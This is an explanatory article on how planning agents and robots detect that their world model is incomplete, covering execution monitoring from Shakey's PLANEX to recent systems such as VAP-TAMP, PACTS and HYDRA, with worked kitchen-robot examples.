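# Planning under incomplete world models: how autonomous agents detect that their model no longer describes reality

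## What does it mean for a planner's model of the world to be incomplete?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing sequences of actions, usually for a robot, an unmanned vehicle or a software agent. The planner is a program that starts with a description of the present situation, a goal, and a model that predicts what each available action will change. It searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal. When the agent carries out the sequence in the real world, the results can differ from the predictions, often because the model leaves something out. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, regard such omissions as inevitable in any model of a complex real setting, whether a person wrote the model or a program derived it from data.

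### A kitchen robot and its rules

Take a robot that clears cups from a kitchen table and puts them on a shelf. A symbolic model describes its kitchen as a set of named facts, such as on(cup, table) or hand-empty. The properties and relations in these facts, which are either true or false, are called predicates. An action is a rule with preconditions, which must hold before the robot acts, and effects, which the action makes true or false:

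```
pick(cup, table)
  preconditions:  at(table), on(cup, table), hand-empty
  effects:        holding(cup), not on(cup, table), not hand-empty
```

Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a Brown University dissertation on robot planning, gives the standard way to compute the next state. If s is the set of facts now true, Add the facts an action makes true and Del the facts it makes false, the predicted next state is (s \ Del) ∪ Add: remove the deleted facts, then put in the added ones. Everything else stays as it was. A planner chains actions by finding ones whose effects supply the preconditions of the next. With the robot at the door and on(cup, shelf) as the goal, four actions are enough:

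```
start               at(door), on(cup, table), hand-empty
go(door, table)     at(table), on(cup, table), hand-empty
pick(cup, table)    at(table), holding(cup)
go(table, shelf)    at(shelf), holding(cup)
place(cup, shelf)   at(shelf), on(cup, shelf), hand-empty
```

Many planners read such rules written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998 for an international planning competition. PDDL keeps the general rules in one file and the particular objects, starting facts and goal in another, so the same pick rule can be used for every cup and every errand.

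Now suppose some cups have just come out of the sink, and wet cups slip through this robot's fingers. The model has no predicate "wet", so a wet cup on the table and a dry one produce the same set of facts. The pick rule applies to both, and the planner returns the same four steps. The plan is valid under the model's rules, but with a wet cup it fails at the second step.

Leaving things out also makes planning possible. The model has no predicate for the cup's colour either, and this causes no problems. Quartey points out that one description may safely cover many physically different scenes, provided the omitted differences do not invalidate the reasoning. Here, a model is incomplete when it lacks an object, predicate, precondition, effect or process that is relevant to the task.

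The other way to predict is with a learned model, which is a program, usually a neural network, fitted to records of what followed each action in the past instead of built from hand-written rules. The network predicts what comes next from a proposed action and the current situation, perhaps given as a camera image. Its gaps can come from its training data as well as from limits on what it can represent. For example, the image may show that a cup is wet by a shine on the glaze, but the network can use that information only if wet cups slipped in the training records.

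One system can also combine the two kinds of model. Quartey trained robot skills that generate a movement and predict which predicates will be true as it unfolds. On two benchmark manipulation tasks, one in a kitchen and one preparing coffee, the predicate predictions were 82 to 91 per cent accurate, depending on the network and training method. A person still had to supply the list of predicates, and Quartey says an incomplete list is one of the things that make planning with such skills brittle.

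### From leaving out to ruling out

Most symbolic planners treat a fact missing from their model as false, which is stronger than ignoring it. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two ways of answering a question from a store of facts. Under the open-world assumption, an answer counts only if it follows from the facts. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that cannot be proved is taken to be false. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes classical planners as making this second assumption.

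The closed-world assumption keeps search simple, but it turns omissions into errors. If the camera misses a cup behind the kettle, the cup is missing from the planner's state, and the planner treats that stretch of counter as free. Quartey warns against inferring that an object is absent because it has not been seen. Golden and colleagues instead built a planner on the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown, so the agent must sense its value. But if this kind of planner is told to put away all the cups, it has to work out when it has found them all and avoid sensing what it already knows.

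The open-world assumption doesn't cover every gap in the model either. It lets the robot treat on(cup2, counter) as unknown because the model can represent that fact. The robot can't mark wetness as unknown because the model has no way to represent it.

According to the standard argument, even a careful designer cannot complete a planner's rules, because nobody can list every condition that an action needs in order to succeed. This is called the qualification problem. *Circumscription*, a 1980 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy, illustrates it with a rowboat. A rowboat can be used to cross a river only if its oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. Each further requirement makes the rule harder to apply, and someone can always think of another. McCarthy imagines posing a river-crossing puzzle to an inventive dunce, who proposes a bridge, then a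 helicopter, then a winged horse, since the puzzle did not exclude them. Told the proper solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

McCarthy's remedy was a formal way of jumping to conclusions. The rule becomes "a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it", and the reasoner conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If someone adds that the boat has a leak, the reasoner drops the conjecture. The same approach spares the pick rule an endless list of qualifications, but McCarthy acknowledges that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. The reader of a puzzle may take that for granted, but a robot that plans this way in the real world is relying on a hypothesis and needs some way to find out if it is false.

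Effects have the same problem, called the ramification problem, because no rule lists everything an action changes. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. Another in South Korea locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The Florida robot could complete its round exactly as designed, and Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that side effects that don't interfere with the task are typically hard to identify at design time.

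### Kinds of gap

The gaps in a model differ in what is missing, and so in what the robot would have to notice.

| What is missing or wrong | In the kitchen | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| An object | A second cup stands behind the kettle | The robot puts a pan down on top of it |
| A precondition | The model has the predicate "open", but the rule for putting a cup in the cupboard does not require an open door | The cup hits the door |
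| An effect | Lowering the dishwasher door also blocks the way to the sink | The next journey fails |
| A predicate | The model has no "wet" | Some cups slip |
| A number | One press of a microwave button adds 5 seconds, and the model has 10 | The food comes out cold |
| A process | The drain has clogged, so water that used to run away now rises | The sink overflows |
| Another agent | Someone takes the cup while the robot crosses the room | The hand closes on air |

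*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot setting a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds. The robot first guessed that each button press added 10 seconds. It compared the display before and after a press, found that the press added only 5, and corrected its rule.

Xiao and colleagues also define the problem formally. The robot's model is M = ⟨S, P, A, T⟩, where P is the set of predicates, S the states those predicates can describe, A the actions, and T the function that predicts the next state from a state and an action. The true model has the same form, ⟨S\*, P\*, A, T\*⟩, but it may contain objects, predicates and effects that M lacks. The robot plans with M, but the true model, which it can't access directly, determines what its actions do.

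In this formulation both models share the same actions. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) drops that restriction. In its example, a farmer has chosen barley seed and fertiliser for several harvests when one year the crop comes up deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. Innes and colleagues think the farmer would be unlikely to discover the fungus or the fungicide just by planting more barley. The farmer's model lacked both a variable, the fungus, and an action, spraying. In the kitchen example, the missing action would be drying the cup with a towel. Innes and colleagues require the agent's starting list of variables and actions to be "incomplete rather than wrong", so learning only adds to the list, though the agent may have to revise its beliefs about what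 causes what.

Whether an agent can learn to act well by searching for missing actions, and how quickly, depends on how easy those actions are to find. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) gave their agent a special "explore" action that has some probability of revealing a new action. They proved that if this probability is too low, the agent can never learn to act near-optimally. If it is somewhat higher, the agent can learn but may need exponential time, and if it is higher still, polynomial time is enough.

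Gaps also differ in when they become apparent. Some prevent the planner from finding a plan, so they appear before the robot moves. When asked for a hot veggie burger, the robot of Xiao and colleagues could find no plan if its starting model contained nothing known to be veggie or to make food hot. Comparing the request with the model showed which concepts were missing. Their method relies on this comparison and assumes that the instruction names the missing concepts. In the wet cup example, the instruction "Put the cup on the shelf" does not mention water, and the planner finds a plan immediately. The first evidence of the gap comes when the cup slips, and the robot detects it only if it checks.

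### Noise, hidden state and model error

A cup can slip even when the robot's model is correct. At least three different situations can cause a slip, and they call for different responses. To illustrate the difference, suppose that 30 per cent of the cups are wet, and that a wet cup slips in 80 per cent of attempts and a dry one in 2 per cent. Over many cups, the robot then fails in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 25.4 per cent of its attempts.

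Noise is randomness in the world itself. Suppose that in a different kitchen every cup is dry, but a jerky finger motor causes a random quarter of all attempts to slip. A model that gives pick a 25 per cent chance of failure is then as good as it can be. After a slip, the next attempt still has a 25 per cent chance of failure, so the right response is to try again.

When the state is hidden, the model contains "wet" with the correct slip rates, but the robot cannot distinguish a wet cup from a dry one with its camera. It starts with a probability of 30 per cent that the cup is wet. One slip raises this to 0.24 / 0.254, or about 94 per cent, and raises the predicted chance of a second slip on the same cup to about 76 per cent, so the robot should now reach for the towel.

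In model error, the cups are the same but the model does not include "wet". A robot that learns from experience will settle on a failure rate of about 25 per cent, which is correct on average but wrong for every cup. After a first slip, it still predicts a 25 per cent chance of failure on the next attempt, when the true figure is 76 per cent.

Planning with probabilities handles noise and hidden state. The usual framework for noise is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Halpern and colleagues define by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each transition between states under each action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds hidden state. The agent receives only clues about which state it is in, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates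 these probabilities by Bayes' rule as clues arrive.

Neither framework, in its standard form, covers the third case. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, attribute this to the frameworks treating learning as the use of data to refine a probability distribution over a fixed set of hypotheses. Bayes' rule shifts probability among those hypotheses but never adds a new one. If the robot's POMDP has a hidden variable for a worn gripper and none for water, a run of wet cups will make the robot increasingly confident that the gripper is worn. McCarthy raised a similar objection to answering the dunce with probabilities, arguing that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before bridges and sea monsters enter the sample space.

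The missing variable still affects what the agent observes. Innes and Lascarides point out that transitions between the states the agent can observe may stop obeying the Markov requirement. In the example with invented numbers, the model represents the robot as being in the same state before both attempts, yet a slip on the first makes a slip on the second three times as likely. Halpern and colleagues see little difficulty in unknown states, because an agent that arrives in a new one can add it to its list. That works when the agent can tell that the state is new. Here the model represents two situations as the same state even though they differ in a way that matters, which is known as state aliasing, and the agent can detect the difference only from the pattern over several attempts.

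Whether something counts as hidden state or model error depends on what the designer put in the model. In the kitchen example, adding "wet" to the model turns a model error into hidden state. A textbook author quoted by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI lists uncertainty about the model separately from uncertainty about the effects of actions, the state of the environment and the behaviour of others. Some methods assign probabilities to alternative models, but somebody or something must first propose the alternatives. Another approach allows an unlimited number of hidden states without specifying what they represent. Innes and Lascarides object that this approach makes no provision for newly discovered actions, and that an agent whose hidden variables have no meaning can't explain its decisions or ask an expert a sensible question.

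Researchers who work with learned models use a related term, epistemic uncertainty, for uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. More data could reduce it, unlike uncertainty due to chance in the world itself. A network that has seen a thousand mugs and three wine glasses should have high epistemic uncertainty about wine glasses. More data will not make up for a missing variable, however. If the input contains no information about wetness, ten thousand more attempts will pin down the 25 per cent very precisely, and the robot will end up with hardly any epistemic uncertainty and the same error.

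### What counts as detecting an error

A detector of model errors can raise a false alarm, which means reporting an error that isn't there, or it can miss a real error. Most detectors score how suspicious a case looks and raise an alarm above some threshold, so lowering the threshold to reduce misses generally increases false alarms. Suppose a detector should flag wet cups, and it gives three dry cups scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two wet cups scores of 0.5 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.4, it flags both wet cups but also the dry cup that scored 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes that false alarm, but the detector then misses the wet cup that scored 0.5.

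To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen novel case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the wet cup scores higher in five of the six pairs of a wet and a dry cup, so the AUC is 0.83. The AUC does not depend on how rare novel cases are. Suppose one cup in a hundred is wet, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the wet cups but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the dry ones. Over a thousand cups, it will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so most of the stops made by a robot that stopped at every alarm would be unnecessary.

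Noticing that something has changed is also different from identifying the change or coping with it. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, call these detecting, characterising and accommodating a novelty, meaning a change that the designers did not anticipate. The kitchen robot detects the novelty when it registers that picks no longer go as predicted, characterises it when it works out that water on the cup is responsible, and accommodates it when it gets cups onto the shelf again, by whatever means.

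From 2019 to 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA ran SAIL-ON, a programme that tested agents on changes hidden from their designers. Holder and colleagues report that how well the agents performed after a change did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it, and that being able to characterise a change did not significantly help them adapt. Some agents coped because their way of working never relied on the thing that changed. For example, a robot that always carries cups with both hands may never drop a wet one, and so may never discover that its model leaves out water.

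## How does a planner notice that an action did not do what the model said?

The most direct method is to record what the model predicts and compare it with what happens as the robot carries out the plan. Researchers call this comparison execution monitoring, and they call the recorded predictions expectations. In a symbolic model, each expectation is a fact, such as holding(cup), that is either true or false. The hard part is choosing which facts to check, because a kitchen model may contain dozens, each check takes time, and most of the facts have nothing to do with the cup.

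### Shakey and the triangle table

An early answer came from work on Shakey, a mobile robot that the California research institute SRI developed from 1966 through 1972 (*Shakey the Robot*). Shakey had wheels, a push bar and a television camera, and a radio link joined it to a computer. A program called STRIPS made its plans, using action rules much like those in the kitchen example. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described a second program, PLANEX, that carried them out. PLANEX had to skip steps that turned out to be unnecessary, repeat steps that had failed, and call for a new plan when the old one could no longer work. Replanning after every action would have avoided many of these problems, but *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) ruled that out because it would take too much computation.

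PLANEX keeps track of the facts that the rest of the plan still needs. Suppose the kitchen robot is already at the table, so three steps remain: pick up the cup, go to the shelf, and place the cup. A triangle table for this plan lists what each step needs and where each fact comes from:

| | True at the start | Added by pick | Added by go | Added by place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed by pick | at(table), on(cup, table), hand-empty | | | |
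| Needed by go | at(table) | – | | |
| Needed by place | – | holding(cup) | at(shelf) | |
| Needed for the goal | – | – | – | on(cup, shelf) |

To find out what must be true before "go", take the row for "go" and the rows below it, but only the columns for facts that exist before the robot goes. That leaves at(table) and holding(cup). The fact at(shelf) drops out because "go" will supply it. Fikes and colleagues call such a set of facts a kernel, and this plan has four:

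```
before pick     at(table), on(cup, table), hand-empty
before go       at(table), holding(cup)
before place    at(shelf), holding(cup)
at the end      on(cup, shelf)
```

If Pre(i) is the set of preconditions of step i and Add(i) is the set of facts it adds, then the kernel for step i is K(i) = Pre(i) ∪ (K(i+1) \ Add(i)), and the last kernel is the goal. If a kernel is true and every action has the effects its rule describes, the remaining steps will complete the task.

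After each action, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal, and executes the step for the first kernel that is true. Suppose the wet cup slips and lands upright on the table. The goal is false, and so is holding(cup), which rules out the kernels for "place" and "go". The kernel for "pick" is true, so the robot tries again. If the cup has rolled onto the floor, no kernel is true and PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan. If somebody has put the cup in the robot's hand, the robot skips "pick" and executes "go".

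PLANEX tests these facts against the robot's stored description of the world, which Shakey's action programs kept up to date. Fikes traced how an errand to push three boxes together might go when the description has one box in the wrong place, omits another, and lists a closed door as open. All three errors concern things that the description can express. The robot bumps into the omitted box, backs away, takes a picture and adds the box to its description, and PLANEX repeats the action. The robot then drives to the first box's listed location and touches nothing, so it takes another picture and corrects the location. The box turns out to be next to its target already, so PLANEX skips the push. At the closed door no kernel is true, so STRIPS finds a detour through two other doors, after which PLANEX returns to the last step of the original plan.

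With the wet cup, by contrast, the robot will keep trying to pick it up as long as it lands back on the table, because PLANEX doesn't count failed attempts. At the invented slip rate of 80 per cent, it needs five attempts on average. PLANEX in effect treats every failure as noise, which is often good enough to finish the errand but gives no indication that the model is missing something.

### Which facts are worth checking?

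The kernel is only one possible choice. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, compare several kinds of expectation, four of which apply directly to the kitchen:

- *Immediate expectations* are the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next.
- *State expectations* are all the facts in the predicted state, including those that no action has touched.
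- *Informed expectations* are the accumulated effects of the robot's actions so far, minus any that later actions were meant to undo.
- *Goal-regression expectations* are the facts that the remaining steps and the goal depend on. The formula is the one that gives PLANEX its kernels.

A longer errand shows how the checks differ. The robot must get three cups onto the shelf, and the third is there from the start. The robot has placed the first cup and is returning to the table for the second. The table below shows which checks would detect various events, assuming that the robot can sense every fact it checks.

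| Event | Immediate | State | Informed | Goal regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone takes the first cup off the shelf | Miss | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Someone takes the second cup off the table | Alarm on arrival | Alarm | Alarm after the failed pick | Alarm |
| Someone takes the third cup off the shelf | Miss | Alarm | Miss | Alarm |
| Someone moves the kettle | No alarm | Unnecessary alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

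All four kinds of expectations would have caught a slip when the robot picked up the first cup. Immediate expectations would miss a later theft of that cup, because the robot checks only once that the cup was placed, and no later action needs the cup. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to switch on several beacons while an opponent switches them off behind it. An agent that checks only immediate expectations can finish its plan and stop without achieving its goal. Checking state expectations rules this out, and experiments have consistently found that agents using them reach their goals more often.

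State expectations can cause unnecessary alarms. If a vehicle's sensors detect unexpected mud, the observed state no longer matches the predicted one, even when the mud is nowhere near the route. Informed expectations avoid this and still guarantee that the goals hold when the agent stops, except for any goal that was already true at the start. In experiments, agents that used informed expectations achieved all their goals with less sensing than agents that used state expectations.

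Checking more facts also creates more chances for sensor error. Suppose the kitchen model contains forty facts. Just after the robot picks up a cup in the three-step plan, it has one informed expectation, two goal-regression expectations, about four immediate expectations and forty state expectations to check. If each check has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly finding a fact false, forty checks will produce at least one false alarm after 33 per cent of actions, compared with 2 per cent for two checks.

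Goal regression requires an explicit goal and a complete plan to work back from, and some agents plan only a few steps ahead. Where it can be used, it looks like the best choice on these figures, since it needs few checks and catches everything that could spoil the plan. However, it ignores any event that doesn't threaten the current plan, which is a mistake if the event is a reason to change the goal. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) studies agents that can change their goals when an expectation fails. In one of its examples, a naval convoy is delivering equipment when an escort ship spots an unknown vessel. The convoy could carry on with its plan, but it might do better to turn back, or to wait while the escorts investigate. Whether an alarm is unnecessary therefore depends partly on whether the agent can reconsider its goal.

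Dannenhauer and colleagues also treat sensing as an action that uses resources such as power and time. They prove that minimising the resources such an agent uses for sensing is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. In practice, an agent has to rely on rules of thumb about what to check and how often.

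Two further refinements reduce false alarms, but each can also hide a real error. For numerical facts, such as the fuel left in a tank, some agents predict a range and raise an alarm only if the reading falls outside it. When a rule lists several possible outcomes, the agent accepts any of them. If the kitchen robot's designer listed "the cup slips" as a possible outcome of pick, even a hundred slips in a row would not count as a discrepancy.

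### Waiting for a second failure

An agent can also tolerate noise by waiting for a failure to repeat. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent, WorldCloner, that does this in simple grid-based games. WorldCloner learns symbolic rules from experience. Each rule gives an action, the range of situations in which the rule applies, and the change the action produces. During training, WorldCloner widens a rule's range when the same change occurs in a new situation and splits the range when the outcome contradicts the rule. It then stops learning and watches for cases where a rule applies but the predicted change does not follow. It signals a novelty when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when its predictions fail on more than two consecutive visits to the same state.

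The games were deterministic, so two failures in a row were strong evidence of a change. The rule works less well in a noisier world. A kitchen robot's model might predict that every pick succeeds, when in fact dry cups slip 2 per cent of the time. Two slips in a row will then set off the alarm about once in 2,550 picks on average, while a wet cup that slips 80 per cent of the time will set it off after about three. But if a jerky finger motor makes a quarter of all picks fail at random, the alarm will go off after about 20 picks. Waiting for four failures in a row would raise that to about 340, but detecting the wet cup would take about seven attempts instead of three. The numerical scores in the next section give finer control over this trade-off between false alarms and slow detection.

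An agent that waits for failures can also miss changes that its usual behaviour doesn't run into. In one of WorldCloner's tests, Balloch and colleagues made a pool of deadly lava harmless, which opened a shorter route to the goal. WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react, because its old route avoided the lava and still worked. DreamerV2, then a leading agent with a neural world model, failed to find the shortcut in 2.5 million steps. Its model kept predicting that the lava was deadly, and the agent trained its behaviour only on those predictions. When the experimenters instead changed which key opened a door, WorldCloner's usual behaviour quickly led to an outcome that violated its model.

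### Asking a vision-language model

To check whether a fact is true, many current robots use a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes VAP-TAMP, a system that generates the questions from the planner's own rules. Before the robot picks up a cup, VAP-TAMP turns each precondition of the action into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the cup on the table?" After the action, it does the same with the facts that the action should have made true, and asks whether the robot is holding the cup. These are immediate expectations, so the robot can fail to notice if someone later removes a cup from the shelf.

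VAP-TAMP puts each question to a vision-language model in five wordings and takes the majority answer. If the answers disagree, or if the model rates the view as too poor to settle the question, the robot moves in a direction the model outputs and looks again. When a fact in its description of the scene turns out to be false, VAP-TAMP corrects it and makes a new plan.

VAP-TAMP succeeded in 88 of 100 trials of four household tasks on a real robot. Something went wrong in 72 of the trials, so the robot must have recovered from many failures. Two earlier systems, OK-Robot and COWP, succeeded in 76 and 69 per cent of trials. OK-Robot is the more informative comparison because it also used a vision-language model to handle problems but did not seek out better views. COWP lacked a motion planner, so its lower score may have little to do with checking whether actions worked.

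A simulated experiment tested precondition checks and effect checks separately and together. The robot completed 66.5 per cent of its tasks on average with both, 53 per cent with effect checks alone and 41.5 per cent with precondition checks alone. The size of the gap between the two kinds of check partly reflects the experiment's design, since Oloo and colleagues made half of all grasps and cuts fail, and such failures are visible only afterwards. They also found that asking about particular facts worked better than asking whether the robot had succeeded at the action as a whole.

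They do not report how often the individual answers were wrong, so the rates of false alarms and misses are unknown. The five wordings offer less protection than they seem to because all five questions go to the same network with the same image. If each answer had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, but one misleading image can affect all five answers. If the cup is resting against the robot's fingers and looks gripped, the network may well answer "yes" to all five, and may also judge that the view is good enough.

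### Skills that predict their own effects

The robot skills mentioned earlier, which generate a movement and predict its symbolic effects, offer another way to run the checks. Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026) call them Predicate-Action Skills, or PACTS, in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*. Given the current camera image, a PACTS network generates the next stretch of movement and, for each moment of it, a number between 0 and 1 for each predicate. It refines the movement and the numbers together from random noise, so that the predicted outcome fits that particular movement. A predicate counts as true if its number is above 0.5. The robot carries out the first part of the movement, takes a new image and repeats the process until the skill's intended effects come out as true. The planner then chooses the next skill.

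On a simulated task in which the robot opens a barrier and pushes two blocks through it, the predicate predictions were 92 to 94 per cent accurate, compared with 75 to 84 per cent for separate networks that predicted only the predicates. On the more realistic kitchen and coffee tasks, the separate networks were more accurate in two of the four configurations that Quartey and colleagues tried. In one demonstration, something closed the barrier's door again while the robot was aligning a block. The predicate predictions changed to match, and the planner sent the robot back to open the door. Recovery is therefore possible, but one run is not enough to tell how often it works.

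PACTS checks are weaker evidence of success than they look. The system decides that the cup is in the hand from a prediction it made just before the latest movement, not from an image taken afterwards. The next prediction uses a new image, so the system can still detect a slip, but Quartey stresses in the dissertation that the predictions are not independent measurements of success. The same network chooses the movement and predicts its result, so if it was never trained on a slipping cup, it may get both wrong for the same reason. Quartey adds that the predicted values are not necessarily calibrated, so a predicate with a value of 0.9 may not hold nine times out of ten.

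### What the checks cannot express

In the wet cup example, the robot closes its fingers and lifts, but the cup slips back onto the table. The model predicted holding(cup), so the robot checks whether this is true, finds that it is false, and detects within a second or so that the pick has failed. Any of the four kinds of expectation would have revealed the failure.

After the failed pick, the robot knows only that holding(cup) is false. It would have got the same result if its finger pads were worn, if its camera had given the wrong position for the handle, or if somebody had taken the cup. A planner that receives only the corrected fact will usually propose another pick, as PLANEX would have done in 1971.

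If asked "Is the cup wet?", the vision-language model might be able to answer correctly from the shine of the water on the glaze. But VAP-TAMP never generates that question, because it takes its questions from the preconditions and effects in the planner's rules, and "wet" appears in none of them. PACTS has the same limitation, since its network predicts only the predicates it was given. Even state expectations, which cover everything the model can describe, compare the predicted and observed states using only the model's existing predicates.

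Most experiments are not designed to expose this weakness. In the simulated tests of VAP-TAMP, every failure the experimenters introduced made a predicate already in the model false: the hand was empty, the door was still shut, or the egg was still whole. Quartey proposes testing robots on tasks whose models deliberately leave out a relevant object or condition, to see whether the robots recognise that something is missing.

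A missing predicate can also do harm without making any check fail. One wet cup in five does not slip. When the robot sets that cup down, on(cup, shelf) is true and the plan succeeds, but water drips into the open bag of flour on the shelf below.

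## When is a mismatch large enough to blame the model?

A check on holding(cup) has only two possible results, but many of a planner's predictions are numbers, and these are almost never exactly right. If the kitchen robot predicts that its hand will stop 30 centimetres above the table and the hand stops at 29.8, the model is probably fine. If it stops at 25, something is wrong, though it could be the measurement. An agent that predicts numbers therefore needs a way to score its errors and a threshold above which it blames the model.

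### A score for a whole plan

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, a DARPA-funded design for planning agents. HYDRA's models use PDDL+, which extends PDDL to represent both quantities and processes that run without the agent, such as a ball falling. Mohan and colleagues built agents for three games. In CartPole++, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. In Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds, it fires birds from a slingshot at pigs sheltering in structures. In PogoStick, which is based on Minecraft, it gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick.

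HYDRA simulates its plan with its own model, which gives a predicted state for each step, and compares these states with the ones it observed. The result is an inconsistency score:

C = (1/n) Σ γ^i ‖observed state i − predicted state i‖

Here n is the number of states, i counts the steps from 0, and the double bars stand for the distance between two states. In the simplest version, HYDRA computes this distance by squaring the error in each variable, adding the squares and taking the square root. True-or-false facts count as 1 or 0. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Sensor noise and rounding errors accumulate during a plan, so the predicted and observed states diverge even when the model is right, and without the discount these late errors could dominate the score.

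Suppose the errors at three successive steps are 0, 0.02 and 0.05, and γ is 0.9:

```
step 0     1    × 0     = 0
step 1     0.9  × 0.02  = 0.018
step 2     0.81 × 0.05  = 0.0405
sum                       0.0585
divided by 3              0.0195
```

The threshold for CartPole++ is 0.009, so HYDRA would conclude that its model no longer fits.

The discount also hides real errors that appear late. With a γ of 0.9, step 60 has a weight of less than 0.002. If the pole began to deviate from the model's predictions only then, with an error of 1 at every remaining step, the score over 200 steps would be about 0.0001, roughly a hundredth of the threshold. With a γ of 0.99, it would be about 0.2. The choice of γ therefore also affects how late in a plan the agent can still detect errors.

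*Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and shorter account of the method, does not divide by n. Without the division, the example scores 0.0585, and longer plans tend to score higher because they have more errors to add up. The choice of units also affects the score. If the designer switched the cart's position from metres to centimetres, the same position error would count a hundred times as much, while an error in the pole's angle would count the same as before.

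Designers also choose which variables enter the score. For CartPole++, Mohan and colleagues used only the position of the cart and the angles of the pole. In Science Birds, comparing every object would not be useful because there are too many and they are modelled too roughly. The score instead adds 50 for each pig whose survival or death the model predicted wrongly, plus the difference between the bird's predicted and observed maximum height. The threshold is 10, so one wrong prediction about a pig exceeds it. In PogoStick, the score is mainly the difference between the predicted and observed numbers of objects, and the threshold is 2.

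### HYDRA's three monitors

The inconsistency score is one of HYDRA's three monitors. The other two detect unknown objects and unexpected rewards. HYDRA uses different combinations of the three in different games.

The unknown-object monitor is simple in PogoStick because the game names each object and HYDRA looks up the name in a list. In Science Birds, a classifier identifies each object from its area, its colours and the number of corners in its outline. Mohan and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on 13,198 examples of 13 known types. The monitor reports a possible novelty when the classifier's confidence in its best answer is below 0.65. At that threshold, the classifier identified all the known types correctly.

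Mohan and colleagues then tested the monitor on six kinds of level with new objects. They count all six as detected, but they also describe a new orange bird that HYDRA did not report because the classifier labeled it as a red one. The classifier can only assign types it already has, so a new object that looks enough like one of them gets a confident label and the monitor reports nothing. Missing the orange bird did little harm because HYDRA could still play the game with it.

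The reward monitor uses a neural network that predicts how many points a shot will earn. Mohan and colleagues trained it on shots from the unchanged game, using most of a set of about 15,000, and its predictions on the rest were very accurate. The monitor's score is the size of the difference between the predicted and actual points. To test it, they mixed shots from changed and unchanged levels and measured how well the score told them apart:

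| Change in Science Birds | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gravity stops acting on birds | 0.909 |
| A butterfly gives nearby pigs extra health | 0.865 |
| A magician turns objects into pigs | 0.855 |
| A radioactive area kills any bird | 0.764 |
| A blue bird splits into five | 0.546 |
| A new styrofoam block appears | 0.536 |
| A new orange bird appears | 0.536 |
| A new object teleports birds | 0.530 |
| A storm begins at a set time and pushes the birds | 0.528 |

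For the last five changes, the monitor did little better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5). It can detect a change only through its effect on the points, which would explain the pattern. Most shots go wrong without gravity, but a new kind of block may earn the usual points, and a storm affects only the birds in the air at the time.

Plan inconsistency can register changes that do not affect the reward, but only if they affect the variables in the inconsistency score. If blocks in Science Birds began to fall more slowly, the inconsistency score would not change as long as the same pigs died and the birds flew as high as before. In CartPole++, Mohan and colleagues raised gravity from 9.81 to 20 metres per second squared, and HYDRA did not play noticeably worse or attempt to repair its model. Gravity has little effect on a pole that the agent keeps nearly upright, so a large error in the model produced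 only small errors in the predicted states. When they raised gravity to 40, HYDRA attempted a repair in 30 per cent of trials.

The same monitor can also detect changes that help the agent. In PogoStick, Mohan and colleagues multiplied the number of logs the agent got from each tree by two, three or five, and HYDRA corrected its model within about one episode in all three cases. HYDRA encountered the change because its usual plan already included cutting down trees, whereas WorldCloner's usual route avoided the harmless lava.

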